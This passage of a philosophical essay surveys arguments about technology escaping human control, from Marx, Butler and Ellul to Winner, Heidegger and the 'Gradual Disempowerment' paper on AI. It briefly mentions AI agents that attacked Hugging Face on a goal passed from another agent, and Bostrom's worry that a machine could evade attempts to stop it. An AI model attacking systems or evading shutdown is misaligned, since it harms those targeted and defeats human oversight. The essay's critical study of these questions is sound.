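But two crashes cannot show how often automation causes this kind of harm, and a captain who had flown by hand all his life might also have pulled the wrong way in a panic. Carr's explanation is still plausible, because the review refers to decades of evidence that monitoring erodes the skills needed to fly. According to the review, automation has also tended to make aviation safer, and a passenger could reasonably accept less practised pilots in return for fewer crashes. So the case supports Coeckelbergh's account of what masters lose,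 but it does not show that the loss outweighs the benefit.

It is also doubtful whether the pilot is the master here. Airlines and manufacturers decide how much of the flying to automate, and pilots work under their orders. Coeckelbergh himself later questions the language of masters and slaves, though he thinks it usefully draws attention to relations between people, such as who holds power and who loses their job.

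### Whose purposes the factory serves

Relations between people were central to Karl Marx's account of machinery. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he first asked what distinguishes a machine from a tool. A common answer was that a person powers a tool, while something else powers a machine. Marx objected that this would make an ox-drawn plough a machine, while a loom that wove 96,000 picks a minute would be a mere tool if one worker drove it by hand.

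Marx looked at who or what handles the tools. At a spinning wheel with a treadle, the foot supplies the power and the hand does the spinning, and the industrial revolution began when machines took over the hand's part. Marx joked that spinners who could manage two threads at once were almost as scarce as two-headed men, whereas the spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the start. The worker's new job was to watch the machine and correct its mistakes, much as a pilot does now.

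A steam engine could drive a whole building of such machines, each passing its product on to the next. Marx called this system a "mechanical monster". In his section on the factory, he wrote that the craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". He meant this literally, since a carpenter decides when to move the saw but a mill hand has to follow the machine's movements. The machine also does much of the work that once required the worker's skill.

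Marx thought that machines dominate workers because of what their owners use them for, not because machines have purposes of their own. He compared two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the system. In the first, the workers together are the subject and the machinery is the object. In the second, the machinery is the subject and the workers are merely its conscious organs. Marx replied that the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital.

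Factory owners use machines to make a profit. Suppose a mill hand works twelve hours a day and needs six of them to produce as much value as his wages are worth. The owner gets the other six hours for nothing, and Marx called the value the worker produces in those hours surplus value. If machinery makes food and clothing so cheap that four hours' work covers the worker's keep, the owner can get eight hours for nothing without lengthening the day. John Stuart Mill had doubted whether all the mechanical inventions made by his time had lightened anyone's daily toil. Marx answered that lightening toil was never the aim of machinery under capitalism.

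So a worker who fears the machine has noticed a real loss of control but is wrong to blame the machine for it. Melman similarly remarked that men may be captives only of other men. The same point explains why a labour-saving device need not save the worker any labour.

But ownership cannot be the whole explanation. If a cooperative bought the mill, its members could slow the looms down, but they would still have to fit their movements to the looms. The old owner's freedom was limited too, because a mill owner who refuses to buy a better machine may lose his business to one who does. Marx knew this and attributed it to competition. If he is right, the purposes of capital are not quite those of any particular capitalist, and his account starts to resemble the system sense of "own ends", which Ellul later took much further.

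### Machines that gain power by being useful

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, described how machines could gain power without a revolt and without anyone planning it. He did so in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch signed "Cellarius". Butler later recalled that the letter was the first part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) to be written.

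Darwin had explained how species change without a designer. Individuals vary, and the traits of those that leave more offspring spread. Butler pointed out that machines vary too, and that people keep and copy the useful ones. Usefulness to people therefore shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. Watches, for example, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

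Butler answered the objection that machines do not reproduce by saying that people do it for them, because people benefit from having more and better machines. A later chapter of the novel adds that red clover also needs a bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

As machines become more useful, people depend on them more and spend more of their lives feeding, repairing and improving them. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well looked after because the machines would need them. His letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that is impossible, he adds, it only proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

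The narrator of *Erewhon* translates a treatise that had persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy their machines. The treatise describes a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots across the floor and up the wall to the light from the window. It argues that if this behaviour involves some consciousness, the more advanced machines may have a little of it too. If it involves none, then human beings descended from things that had no consciousness at all, so conscious machines could descend from the present ones.

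This removes an objection to the possibility of conscious machines but doesn't show that any will exist. Butler's main argument doesn't depend on them, because the potato reaches the light whether or not it is conscious. The writer of the treatise fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and he wants people to stop the process "while we can still check it".

Butler was a satirist. In the same letter to The Press, he claims that our eating of meat has given farm animals far more happiness than it has taken from them. Although his call for war on the machines was therefore probably not a serious proposal, his argument still deserves an answer.

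Butler's argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to supremacy. People depend on wheat, sow it every year and protect it from weeds, but wheat does not rule them, because it cannot threaten to stop growing unless they obey. Dependence gives power to those who can use it to bargain, and in 1863 those were the owners of the engines. Butler's closing argument has the same fault. People's inability to destroy every machine shows how much they need machines, but it does not show that machines rule them, since people could not give up farming either.

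Butler's account of selection is also somewhat reassuring, because people tend to stop making machines that serve nobody. But this works only if they notice the harm while they can still go back. The residents of the car city described earlier noticed only when their shops were already too far away to walk to. Butler's argument would be much stronger if machines could act to keep people dependent on them, and he did expect them to acquire a "self-regulating, self-acting power".

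The novel contains a rival treatise, whose writer argues that machines are only extra limbs. A spade extends the forearm, and people don't fear losing control to their own arms. This argument applies to tools Aristotle's picture of the slave as a detached part of the master's body. The picture fits a spade quite well but a cotton mill much less well, because the mill belongs to someone other than the people who work in it.

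### The wish for obedient slaves

In *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon wrote that he thought the idea of rebellious machines rested on a confusion. No cultured person would speak of figures painted on a canvas as if they had good or bad intentions, he wrote, yet the same person talks about machines that threaten humanity. Simondon found two contradictory attitudes in the culture of his time. People treated machines as mere assemblies of matter, useful but without deeper meaning, and also imagined them as robots with hostile intentions, always liable to rebel. To keep the first attitude despite the second, they spoke of putting machines at the service of man, believing that enslaving them was a sure way to prevent a rebellion.

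Simondon considered the robot a myth, no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He thought people who worship machines are wrong to treat automation as the measure of perfection. He argued that making a machine fully automatic means sacrificing many of its possible uses. A better machine keeps a "margin of indeterminacy", some openness in how it works, which lets it respond to outside information. Such machines need a person to coordinate them, as musicians need a conductor, who has to follow the same piece as they do. He contrasted this conductor with an overseer of slaves. He wanted children to learn what self-regulation and positive feedback are, just as they learn mathematical theorems.

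His diagnosis fits *R.U.R.* well, where the makers want workers without inner lives and end up fighting rebels. But the two attitudes he describes contradict each other only if a machine needs an inner life to work against people. A target-seeking torpedo is an assembly of matter, but unlike a painted figure, it changes course to follow a ship.

The openness that Simondon admired in machines can also make them harder to predict. He accepted that two machines can exchange information directly, but he expected a person to regulate the exchange. When the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face received their goal from another agent, no person was regulating the exchange.

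The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". The name implies that the problem lies in the frightened person rather than in the machine. Asimov thought that engineers would build safeguards into robots, as they do into other tools, and he gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless doing so breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so breaks either of the other two.

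Asimov's own stories still partly picture the robot as a slave. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that robots are superior to people and would resent being dominated, and that only the first law keeps them slavish. This combines the fear of revolt with the hope that enslavement will prevent it, as Simondon described. But the trouble in the story starts with a badly specified order, before there is anything like a revolt. An irritated engineer tells a robot to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 others that look exactly like it.

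### Frankenstein as a story of abandonment

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) only partly fits the complex that Asimov named after it. The creature does tell Victor Frankenstein, "You are my creator, but I am your master", which sounds like a slave revolt. But Victor had fled from the creature on the night it came to life, and later tore apart the unfinished companion he had promised it. A family had also driven it away when they saw it, after it had taught itself to speak by secretly watching them.

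Winner, in *Autonomous Technology*, therefore reads the novel as a story about people who fail to care for what they create. The French sociologist Bruno Latour agreed in his essay *Love Your Monsters* (2011), arguing that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it.

If *Frankenstein* is about revolt, makers should build stronger restraints or not build the thing at all. If it is about abandonment, they should stay with what they have made, watch what it does and change it when it does harm. Victor lost the chance to correct his creature when he ran away on the first night, without any struggle for power.

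The novel doesn't settle which reading is right. The creature insists that it was good until misery made it a fiend, but it has already killed a child when it says this, so it has reason to make excuses. Victor warns against ambition, and the subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, recalls a figure whom the gods punished for giving people fire.

The abandonment reading also applies only partly to real technology, because the creature suffers from neglect and a loom doesn't. The point about the maker's neglect still holds, since neglect can cause harm even when the machine feels no resentment. Jessica, the teenager with the hand-me-down laptop, was harmed because nobody had kept it secure. But care helps only as long as the maker can still correct the machine, and even an attentive Victor would lose control of one that found ways around his corrections.

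## Technology as a whole that no one steers

Victor Frankenstein made his creature, so he was clearly the one who should have looked after it. No one has that responsibility for modern technology as a whole, because millions of people build and run separate parts of it. Several twentieth-century writers argued that the whole has escaped human control even though people can control most of its parts. Their arguments concern "own ends" in the system sense, so none of them requires a conscious machine.

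### Ellul and the most efficient method

Jacques Ellul, who taught law and sociology at Bordeaux, published *La Technique ou l'Enjeu du siècle* in 1954. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, came out ten years later. *Ellul and Technique* takes his definition of technique from the book's preface. The term covers the most efficient rational methods available at a given time in every field, so it includes filing systems, sales courses and propaganda campaigns as well as machinery such as power looms.

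People have always had techniques, such as striking a flint to get a spark. According to Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Ellul thought that earlier societies used techniques in only a few areas of life, made little effort to perfect them and seldom passed them on to other regions. Techniques had to fit in with the rest of life. Ellul thought this ended around 1800, when several conditions happened to coincide, including a growing population, a favourable economy and a society that had become easy to reshape.

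Since then, Ellul argued, the most efficient method has displaced its rivals almost automatically. Once people measure two methods against each other, they don't choose which one wins, just as they don't choose whether 4 is greater than 3. Anyone who prefers the less efficient method loses to those who use the better one, because the efficient army wins the war and the efficient factory sells more. Ellul thought that a manager who picks the faster machine is only recording the result of a comparison, even though he seems to be making a decision.

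Ellul also held that technique augments itself, because each technique creates problems that people can solve only with further techniques. Factories with better machines produced more goods, so their owners needed new ways to sell them. People moved to the cities to make and buy the goods, and then somebody had to plan the cities and provide mass entertainment to make life there bearable. Heystee extends the chain to AI, suggesting that engineers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier technology had produced so much data. Nobody has to want the whole chain, since each person is only solving an immediate problem.

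Ellul argued that techniques depend on one another, so people cannot keep the good ones and refuse the rest. For example, he claimed that nuclear research had to produce the bomb before it could produce the power station. The example is weak, because Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb. The team was working for the bomb project, but that was due to the war and its budget, not because physics required the bomb to come first.

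Ellul concluded that technique is autonomous, and that human autonomy cannot coexist with it. In an efficient procedure, a person who follows their own judgement is a source of error. Designers therefore remove the person where they can, and where they can't, they train the person to behave more like the machine. Any real choice that remains is a part of the work that has not yet become technical. The argument runs roughly as follows:

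1. When people judge methods by efficiency, calculation settles which method they adopt.
2. People who keep a less efficient method lose out to those who don't, so efficient methods spread.
3. Each new technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve, so technique reaches more and more areas of life.
4. People control technique only if they can turn down an efficient method for the sake of something else.
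5. So the further technique spreads, the less people control it.

The premise about calculation is the easiest to doubt. Efficiency is output divided by input, and somebody has to decide what counts as each before anyone can calculate it. If a town judges its high street by how many cars get through in an hour, the most efficient design has four lanes and no crossings, but the design would be quite different if the town counted the children who walk to school safely.

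Ellul's best reply is that people tend to count what their instruments can register. Winner gives the example of American schools, where pupils spent much of their time preparing for multiple-choice tests that a computer could mark. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that they wouldn't require writing if the tests didn't require it. This is one official's testimony and doesn't measure any decline in writing, but it shows how schools can come to value what a machine can mark without anyone defending that choice.

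In *Confronting the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, Matlack (2014) stresses that Ellul's claim was about technology as a whole, which Ellul thought had outgrown control even if people can govern single technologies. Matlack also calls it unjust to describe Ellul as a doomsayer, since his other writings contain a message of freedom and hope. That hope has to come from outside the argument, however, and anyone who accepts all four premises will want to know which of them a free person could make false.

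### Heidegger on a world that looks like stock

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published *The Question Concerning Technology* in the same year as Ellul's book. He calls the instrumental view of technology "uncannily correct". A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine and a sawmill in the Black Forest are both means that people built for their own ends. But he thinks a correct statement about a thing can still miss its essence, what makes it the kind of thing it is.

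Heidegger looked for the essence of technology in the Greek word *techne*, craft. A silversmith who makes a chalice considers the silver, the shape of a chalice and the sacrifice it is for, and brings into view something that was not there before. Heidegger called this revealing. He thought modern technology also reveals things, but as supplies. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company sees land as a coal deposit, to dig up and stockpile until somebody wants the heat. For the power company, the Rhine is a source of water pressure. Even as a river in a landscape, Heidegger argued, it is there for the holiday industry to send tour groups to look at.

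Heidegger called things that appear in this way "standing-reserve". His term for the way of revealing that makes them appear so is *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". Enframing applies to people as well. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) cites the phrase "human resources" and holidays that people take to "recharge" so that they can be more productive when they get back.

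If technology is a means, everything seems to depend on handling it properly, and Heidegger remarks that the will to master it grows more urgent as it threatens to slip from human control. But trying to master it can make the problem worse. A government that responds to a runaway industry by listing, monitoring and directing everything in it turns still more of the world, including the industry's workers, into stock.

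Ellul makes a causal claim about what determines which methods people adopt, while Heidegger makes a claim about how things appear to people, whoever decides. If campaigners stop a dam, this counts against Ellul, because people have rejected an efficient method for the sake of something else. It need not count against Heidegger, especially if the campaigners won by showing that the river was worth more as a tourist resource. The two also disagree about where modern technique came from. Heystee notes that Ellul saw it as the result of a coincidence, while Heidegger saw it as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years old. But *The Question Concerning Technology* describes this destiny as "never a fate that compels", and a person who notices it can begin to relate to technology freely.

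Heidegger's account is hard to test because his followers can redescribe almost any protest as a dispute about resources. His historical claim is easier to check, and it is doubtful. Medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it, so people were storing energy for later use long before modern physics. A defender can reply, probably correctly, that the miller did not see the whole valley as a store of energy. But this makes enframing a matter of degree, while the essay presents modern technology as different in kind.

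### Winner on ends that change to fit the means

Winner's account is easier to test, because it describes what organisations do. He begins with the ordinary idea of tool use, in which a person has a goal, picks a tool to achieve it and judges the result by that goal. He thinks large systems seldom work like this, because most people deal with them at only one point. Someone who switches on a lamp, for example, played no part in setting the electricity company's goals or designing its network.

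Winner often finds reverse adaptation in such systems. It can happen to one person, as when a reader takes a speed-reading course and starts to judge reading by words per minute. It can also happen to a whole organisation, for which Winner lists five patterns. In each, the people who run a large system get round something that is supposed to steer it.

| What should steer the system | What the people running it do | Winner's examples |
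|---|---|---|
| Customers in a market | Buy up suppliers, use their size to set prices, or sign long contracts | General Motors, US Steel |
| Elected politicians and regulators | Influence the laws and agencies that govern them | Railways, oil companies |
| A goal that they can finish | Look for a new mission to suit the existing staff and equipment | NASA after the Moon landings |
| People's own needs | Create demand through advertising and design | Consumer goods |
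| Public judgement of how much is enough | Publicise a threat or a shortage | Weapons "gaps", energy crises |

NASA's history shows the steps. President Kennedy gave the agency the goal of landing people on the Moon, and in 1969 it did so. Winner says NASA then proposed new jobs for itself, including a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, flights to Mars and colonies in space. The projects had little in common, but the argument for them was always that the country should not let such a team of people and equipment fall apart. If NASA had been an ordinary tool, the government would have looked for another job that needed doing and kept the agency only if it suited the job.

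He finds the same reasoning behind military aircraft. The nation may not need a new bomber, but the company needs the contract and the city needs the company, so people conclude that the nation needs the bomber. Everyone involved wants something reasonable, such as a job or a solvent city. Yet defence, which the bomber was originally meant to serve, has become the argument for building it.

The history of NASA supports Winner only in part. Congress cut the agency's share of federal spending from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody could control it. But politicians shrank NASA without reconsidering its purpose, and the agency still got its space shuttle. Winner claims only that the patterns he describes are a tendency, not that they are universal. He says that there is nothing inherently wrong with them, and that he has not tested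 how much public or private spending follows them.

Winner also disagrees with Ellul about the state. Ellul expected large systems to become so entangled that only the state could coordinate them, so he thought the state would end up controlling them all. Winner doubts this because, if oil and power companies can shape the agencies that regulate them, the state is often adapting to the companies.

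### Captive to other people

Winner writes that a system "may decide" or "seeks" something, although he means a large group that includes people. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt disliked this way of talking as much as Melman did. In *Thinking About Technology* (2000), he defined technology as "humanity at work" and argued that people who treat it as one thing with its own direction stop asking who decided what. In the NASA case, one can find out who decided. Particular administrators wrote the proposals, and particular members of Congress, whom voters can remove, voted for them.

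Ellul's defenders can accept the point about language. Heystee concedes that Ellul often writes as if technique acted by itself, when it exists only in what people and machines do, and he tries to restate Ellul's claims in terms of people. The restated claims hold up fairly well. If everyone in the NASA case were replaced by someone else with ordinary motives, the new administrator would still have thousands of staff to find work for, and the new senator would still have a factory to keep open. If the result would be much the same whoever held the posts, naming the people who held them does little to explain it.

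Melman and Pitt are right about cases where a different person would have acted differently, which probably include some weapons programmes. A critic of a technology therefore has to find out whether a different person would have acted differently before blaming either a person or a system.

### Designs that could have gone otherwise

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle of the 1870s, which had a huge front wheel, to dispute the idea that calculation determines which design wins. Athletic young men thought it fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous because it threw riders over the handlebars. Because people disagreed about what a bicycle was for, they could not agree on which design was best. When air-filled tyres appeared in the late 1880s, their makers promoted them as a way to reduce vibration,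 which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. The racers changed their minds about the tyres when bicycles fitted with them began to win races. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres then became the standard.

This is good evidence against Ellul's premise about calculation, because for years there was no agreed quantity to calculate. But the ending gives his premise a little support, because the racers were persuaded by speed, which anyone with a watch can measure. Winner raised a different objection in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), which was that this kind of history studies the groups that had a say in a design but neglects those that had none, along with the design's later effects on people's lives.

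The philosopher Andrew Feenberg drew a political conclusion from the same openness. He argued that if designs embody choices, many more people could take part in making those choices. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of people in the United States in the first half of the nineteenth century, and in 1852, after decades of argument, Congress imposed strict safety rules. Democratic politics had changed what "efficient" meant, because engineers now looked for the cheapest boiler that met the rules.

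Safety inspection solved a problem of technique with more technique, as Ellul could reply, but people still chose the end that the inspectors served, and his argument says they can't. A stronger objection to Feenberg is that boilers were an easy case, because the deaths were visible, one legislature governed the rivers, and nobody had to give up steamboats. In the car city, residents could demand cleaner exhausts much more easily than they could undo the distances between their homes and shops. Feenberg shows that people can redesign technology democratically, but not that they will usually do so in time.

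### Determinism and momentum

Ellul's position is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology has the greater influence. The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between determinism and the view of Pinch and Bijker. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the growth of electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London.

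Ellul himself used electricity as an example. He wrote that separate networks could not stay separate for long, because all technical men demand that they be joined. But London's networks stayed separate for decades because local authorities wanted to keep their own supply. Around the end of the First World War, the city still had dozens of suppliers using different voltages and frequencies. Local politics delayed a more efficient, joined system until Parliament set up a national grid in 1926.

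Hughes argued that large systems acquire "technological momentum". Society shapes a system while it is young. As the system grows, it gathers equipment, trained staff, investors and laws suited to its present course, and it becomes harder to redirect. The owners of a finished power network mostly lacked the freedom to change course that bicycle makers still had in the 1880s. Momentum does not give a system a purpose, however, and a large enough shock can overcome it. American carmakers had built big cars for decades, but they had to start building smaller ones after the oil embargo of 1973 raised the price of petrol.

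The idea of momentum fits the bicycle, the boiler and the car city better than Ellul's account or those of his opponents. Its weakness is that nobody can measure momentum in advance, so historians can explain any reform's failure or success afterward by saying the system had too much momentum or too little.

### Welcoming a technology with its own direction

Some writers accept much of Ellul's description of technology and welcome what it describes. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the American writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "technium" to the whole system of technology, which he thinks continues the evolution of life. By its "wants" he means tendencies, not conscious wishes, and he thinks they lead towards greater complexity, more diversity and more choices for people. He believes technology has a direction partly because people often invent the same thing independently. On one day in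 1876, for example, the US Patent Office received papers describing a telephone on behalf of both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray.

Such coincidences suggest that someone was going to invent the telephone at about that time, but not who would own the network or what calls would cost. Kelly agrees that such details are open. He also wants people to keep some influence over technology, and he admires how Amish communities try out a new device and watch its effects before deciding whether to allow it.

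Accelerationists go further. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that would leave humanity behind, and he welcomed it. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams kept the name in their 2013 manifesto but wanted to free technology from capitalism and plan its development collectively. The "effective accelerationism" that spread among American technologists from 2022 is closer to Land's view. Its supporters hold that the growth of intelligence and energy use follows a tendency of the physical universe, and that people should not try to slow it down.

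But a process can have a direction without the direction being good. Rivers tend to flood, and people build dykes to stop them. Kelly has a better argument from history. He thinks technology has done slightly more good than harm in each generation, and that this small surplus adds up. However, that record comes from a time when industries needed workers and governments needed taxpayers. If technology did good largely because it depended on people, the record is a poor guide to the future.

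### Gradual disempowerment

That possibility is the basis of the most developed recent argument of this kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) claims that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It says that people keep all three roughly in line with human wishes in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because none of the three can run without them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

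In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. Governments need taxes, soldiers, and officials who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do to them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence to fade if AI systems can do almost all human work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep people in charge would lose to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, because a strike does not hurt an employer who doesn't need the strikers. They compare the governments that could result to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

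Repairing one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their earnings. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event.

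The argument improves on Ellul's because it ties control to a specific condition, people's usefulness, and includes ways to check whether that condition is failing. Researchers could track the share of income that goes to AI rather than to workers, or the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Norway already provides a partial test of the comparison with oil states. It has lived partly on oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, apparently because it had strong institutions before the oil. So deliberate control can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its people. But Norway still needs its people as nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so its example can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them.

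Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues technologically deterministic. He objects that in this scenario, feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people do resist, as when the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike for rules about AI. He expects blocs to form for and against AI, and thinks that the people whose jobs it threatens, many of them skilled professionals, may organise better than the weavers did. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a single worldwide drift.

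The criticism is fair, since *Gradual Disempowerment* deals with revolt mainly by predicting that AI-assisted police could stop it before it began. But not all of Jedlička's examples support his case. He admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and the looms spread anyway. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of power to disappear. If both sides are right, resistance could work, but mainly while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

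Advice from obedient AI systems does not remove the pressure to compete, though some people would ask these systems for help in keeping control. Similarly, both sides in a lawsuit can hire excellent lawyers and still spend more than either wanted.

### Whether control is already lost

Heystee argues that people who fear a future rogue AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, overlook that technological development is already out of control. He uses "out-of-control" to mean that something runs counter to human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. He says a society organised for efficiency already fits that description.

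Ellul's account gives some support to the claim that nobody chose technology's overall direction, but less to the claim that this direction is against human interests. Vaccination, for example, is an efficient technique that prevents children's deaths, which is a human end by almost any standard. The steamboat rules also show that people can sometimes bring a technology back into line with their purposes.

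Even if Heystee is right about the present, Bostrom has a separate worry, that a machine could get round attempts to stop it. Residents of the car city cannot easily live without cars, but any of them can stop one. They would lose even that ability with such a machine. Heystee notes that groups campaigning for AI safety expect competition to push developers into taking risks. If they are right, the loss of control he describes makes a rogue machine more likely, which is a reason to take Bostrom's worry more seriously.

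### Whether competition explains it

Competition appears in nearly all these accounts, from Ellul's efficient armies to the companies and states in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and perhaps it is enough on its own to leave technology with no one steering it. Suppose two insurers are deciding whether to keep paying staff to check the decisions of their AI systems. If both keep the staff, each makes a profit of 10 million. If only one drops them, it makes 14 million by undercutting the other, which makes 4 million. If both drop them, the price war leaves each with 8 million. Each insurer earns more without the staff whatever its rival does, so both drop them and end up with 8 million instead of 10 million, though neither wanted this and their AI systems had no goal beyond processing claims.

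Here competition is enough to explain the drift, and why it doesn't help much if only one insurer has a conscience. But a law that makes both companies keep the staff would solve the problem, and the insurers might welcome it. So competition takes control away from people only if nobody can set rules for all the competitors. Such rules may be impossible because the companies influence the legislators, which is one of Winner's patterns, or because the competitors are states, which have no legislature above them. Rivalry between states is therefore harder to control, although governments sometimes sign arms treaties and keep them.

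Competition does not explain everything that these authors describe. Heidegger's claim is about how people see a river, and the people running a monopoly can see it as stored power just as easily. Reverse adaptation can also happen without rivals. NASA went looking for new missions after it had won the race to the Moon. American power companies in the 1970s mostly had no competitors in their own areas, yet Winner found that they warned of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise appliances that used more electricity.

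## Uncanny machines, controlling machines and shame before machines

A single harmless machine can disturb the person standing in front of it in a way that the sight of a power network rarely does. Visitors to a waxworks feel uneasy because they cannot tell whether a figure is alive. A psychiatric patient believes a distant machine puts thoughts into her head. A man at an exhibition hides his hands because the machines work so much better than hands do. All three reactions can look like a fear of machines, but they have different causes, and only the patient believes she has lost control.

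### The uncanny and the doll Olympia

The German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch (1906) argued in *On the Psychology of the Uncanny* that the most reliable cause of uncanny feelings is doubt about whether a thing is alive. In one of his examples, a traveller in an ancient forest sits down on a tree trunk, and the trunk begins to move. The traveller feels terror as long as he doesn't know what is moving. Once he sees that it is a giant snake, he is only afraid that it will hurt him. The uncanny feeling is therefore different from the fear of harm, and it ends once the person knows what the thing is. For this reason, Jentsch expected experts to feel it rarely.

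Ernst Jentsch wrote that a small clockwork toy disturbs hardly anyone, but life-size automata that dance or blow trumpets easily do, and more so the more lifelike they are. An epileptic fit can horrify onlookers for the reverse reason, that a person suddenly looks like a mechanism. Waxworks are harder for his theory to explain, because some visitors still dislike a figure after they have decided that it is wax. He suggested that half-conscious doubts return each time they look. That may be true, but it is hard to refute because people barely notice such doubts.

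Jentsch mentioned the stories of E. T. A. Hoffmann, and Sigmund Freud (1919) used one of them to argue against him in *The ‘Uncanny’*. The story, "The Sandman" (1816), is about a student called Nathaniel, who since childhood has feared a figure who tears out children's eyes. He looks through a spyglass he bought from an optician, Coppola, and sees Olympia, the beautiful and strangely still daughter of a professor. He falls in love with Olympia and forgets his fiancée. Then he finds the professor and Coppola fighting over Olympia, sees that she is an eyeless wooden doll, and goes mad.

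Jentsch would attribute the story's uncanniness to readers' uncertainty about whether Olympia is a woman or a doll. Freud replied that this uncertainty is "quite irrelevant" to the story's main effect, which comes from the Sandman and the threat to the eyes. Readers know by the end that Coppola is the Sandman of Nathaniel's childhood, but this doesn't make the story less uncanny.

Hoffmann's "The Sandman" gives some support to both Jentsch and Freud. Before anyone knows that Olympia is an automaton, Nathaniel's friend Siegmund tells him that the other students find her uncanny because she seems only to be acting like a living being, which is the doubt Jentsch described. But Jentsch's theory does not explain why Nathaniel breaks down when his doubt ends and he sees the empty sockets in her wooden face.

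Freud offered two explanations of his own. In one, the uncanny is something familiar that a person has repressed and that returns. He took the fear of losing one's eyes to stand for a boy's fear of castration by his father, and argued that much in "The Sandman" seems arbitrary without this reading. But other readings also explain the eyes. They may stand for Nathaniel's ability to tell a living woman from a doll, since he falls in love with a doll while looking through a spyglass.

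*Explaining Freud's concept of the uncanny* (Oxford University Press, 2019) points out that people often overlook the other explanation, which matters more for machines. As children we believe that the things around us are alive and that wishes have magical power. We outgrow these beliefs but keep traces of them, and an event that seems to confirm one of them feels uncanny. Freud noted that children aren't afraid of their dolls coming to life and may even want it, so an adult who is frightened when a doll turns its head may be afraid of something she once hoped for. One of his patients was still convinced at the age of eight that her dolls would come to life if she looked at them intently enough.

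Freud was closer to Jentsch than he admitted. He wrote that outgrown beliefs produce an uncanny feeling only if there is a "conflict of judgement" about whether they might be true after all, and such a conflict is a kind of uncertainty. He also gave a reason why this uncertainty feels uncanny when most others, such as not remembering whether you locked the front door, do not.

Neither explanation requires a machine with ends of its own. Olympia dances, plays the piano and sighs when her makers want her to, and she never disobeys them.

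### The machine that controls thoughts

*The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*, by the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk (1919), describes patients who believed that a machine was acting on them from a distance. They described its boxes, cranks, wires and batteries but could not explain how it worked. They said it showed them flat pictures on walls or windowpanes, put thoughts into their heads or drained them away, moved their limbs and gave them rashes.

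The patients believed that the machine was operated by enemies, mostly doctors who had treated them. They did not think it had purposes of its own. In this respect the delusion is closer to Jessica's hacked laptop than to a story about rebellious robots.

Tausk's main case was Natalija A., a deaf woman of thirty-one who had studied philosophy. She said that an electrical machine made in Berlin had controlled her for six and a half years. It had the shape of her body, with a trunk like a coffin lid and batteries for organs. If somebody struck the machine, she felt the blow in the same place. She believed that a professor whose proposal she had refused was operating it, and that he had turned to it only after failing to influence her by suggestion.

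Tausk attributed such cases to a "loss of ego boundaries". He argued that a small child does not yet know where it ends and the world begins. It discovers its own hands and feet as if they were foreign objects, and it assumes that its parents know its thoughts until it first succeeds in lying to them. He thought this boundary breaks down in schizophrenia. One sixteen-year-old patient laughed whenever he asked what she was thinking, because she assumed that her thoughts were in his head too and that he must be joking.

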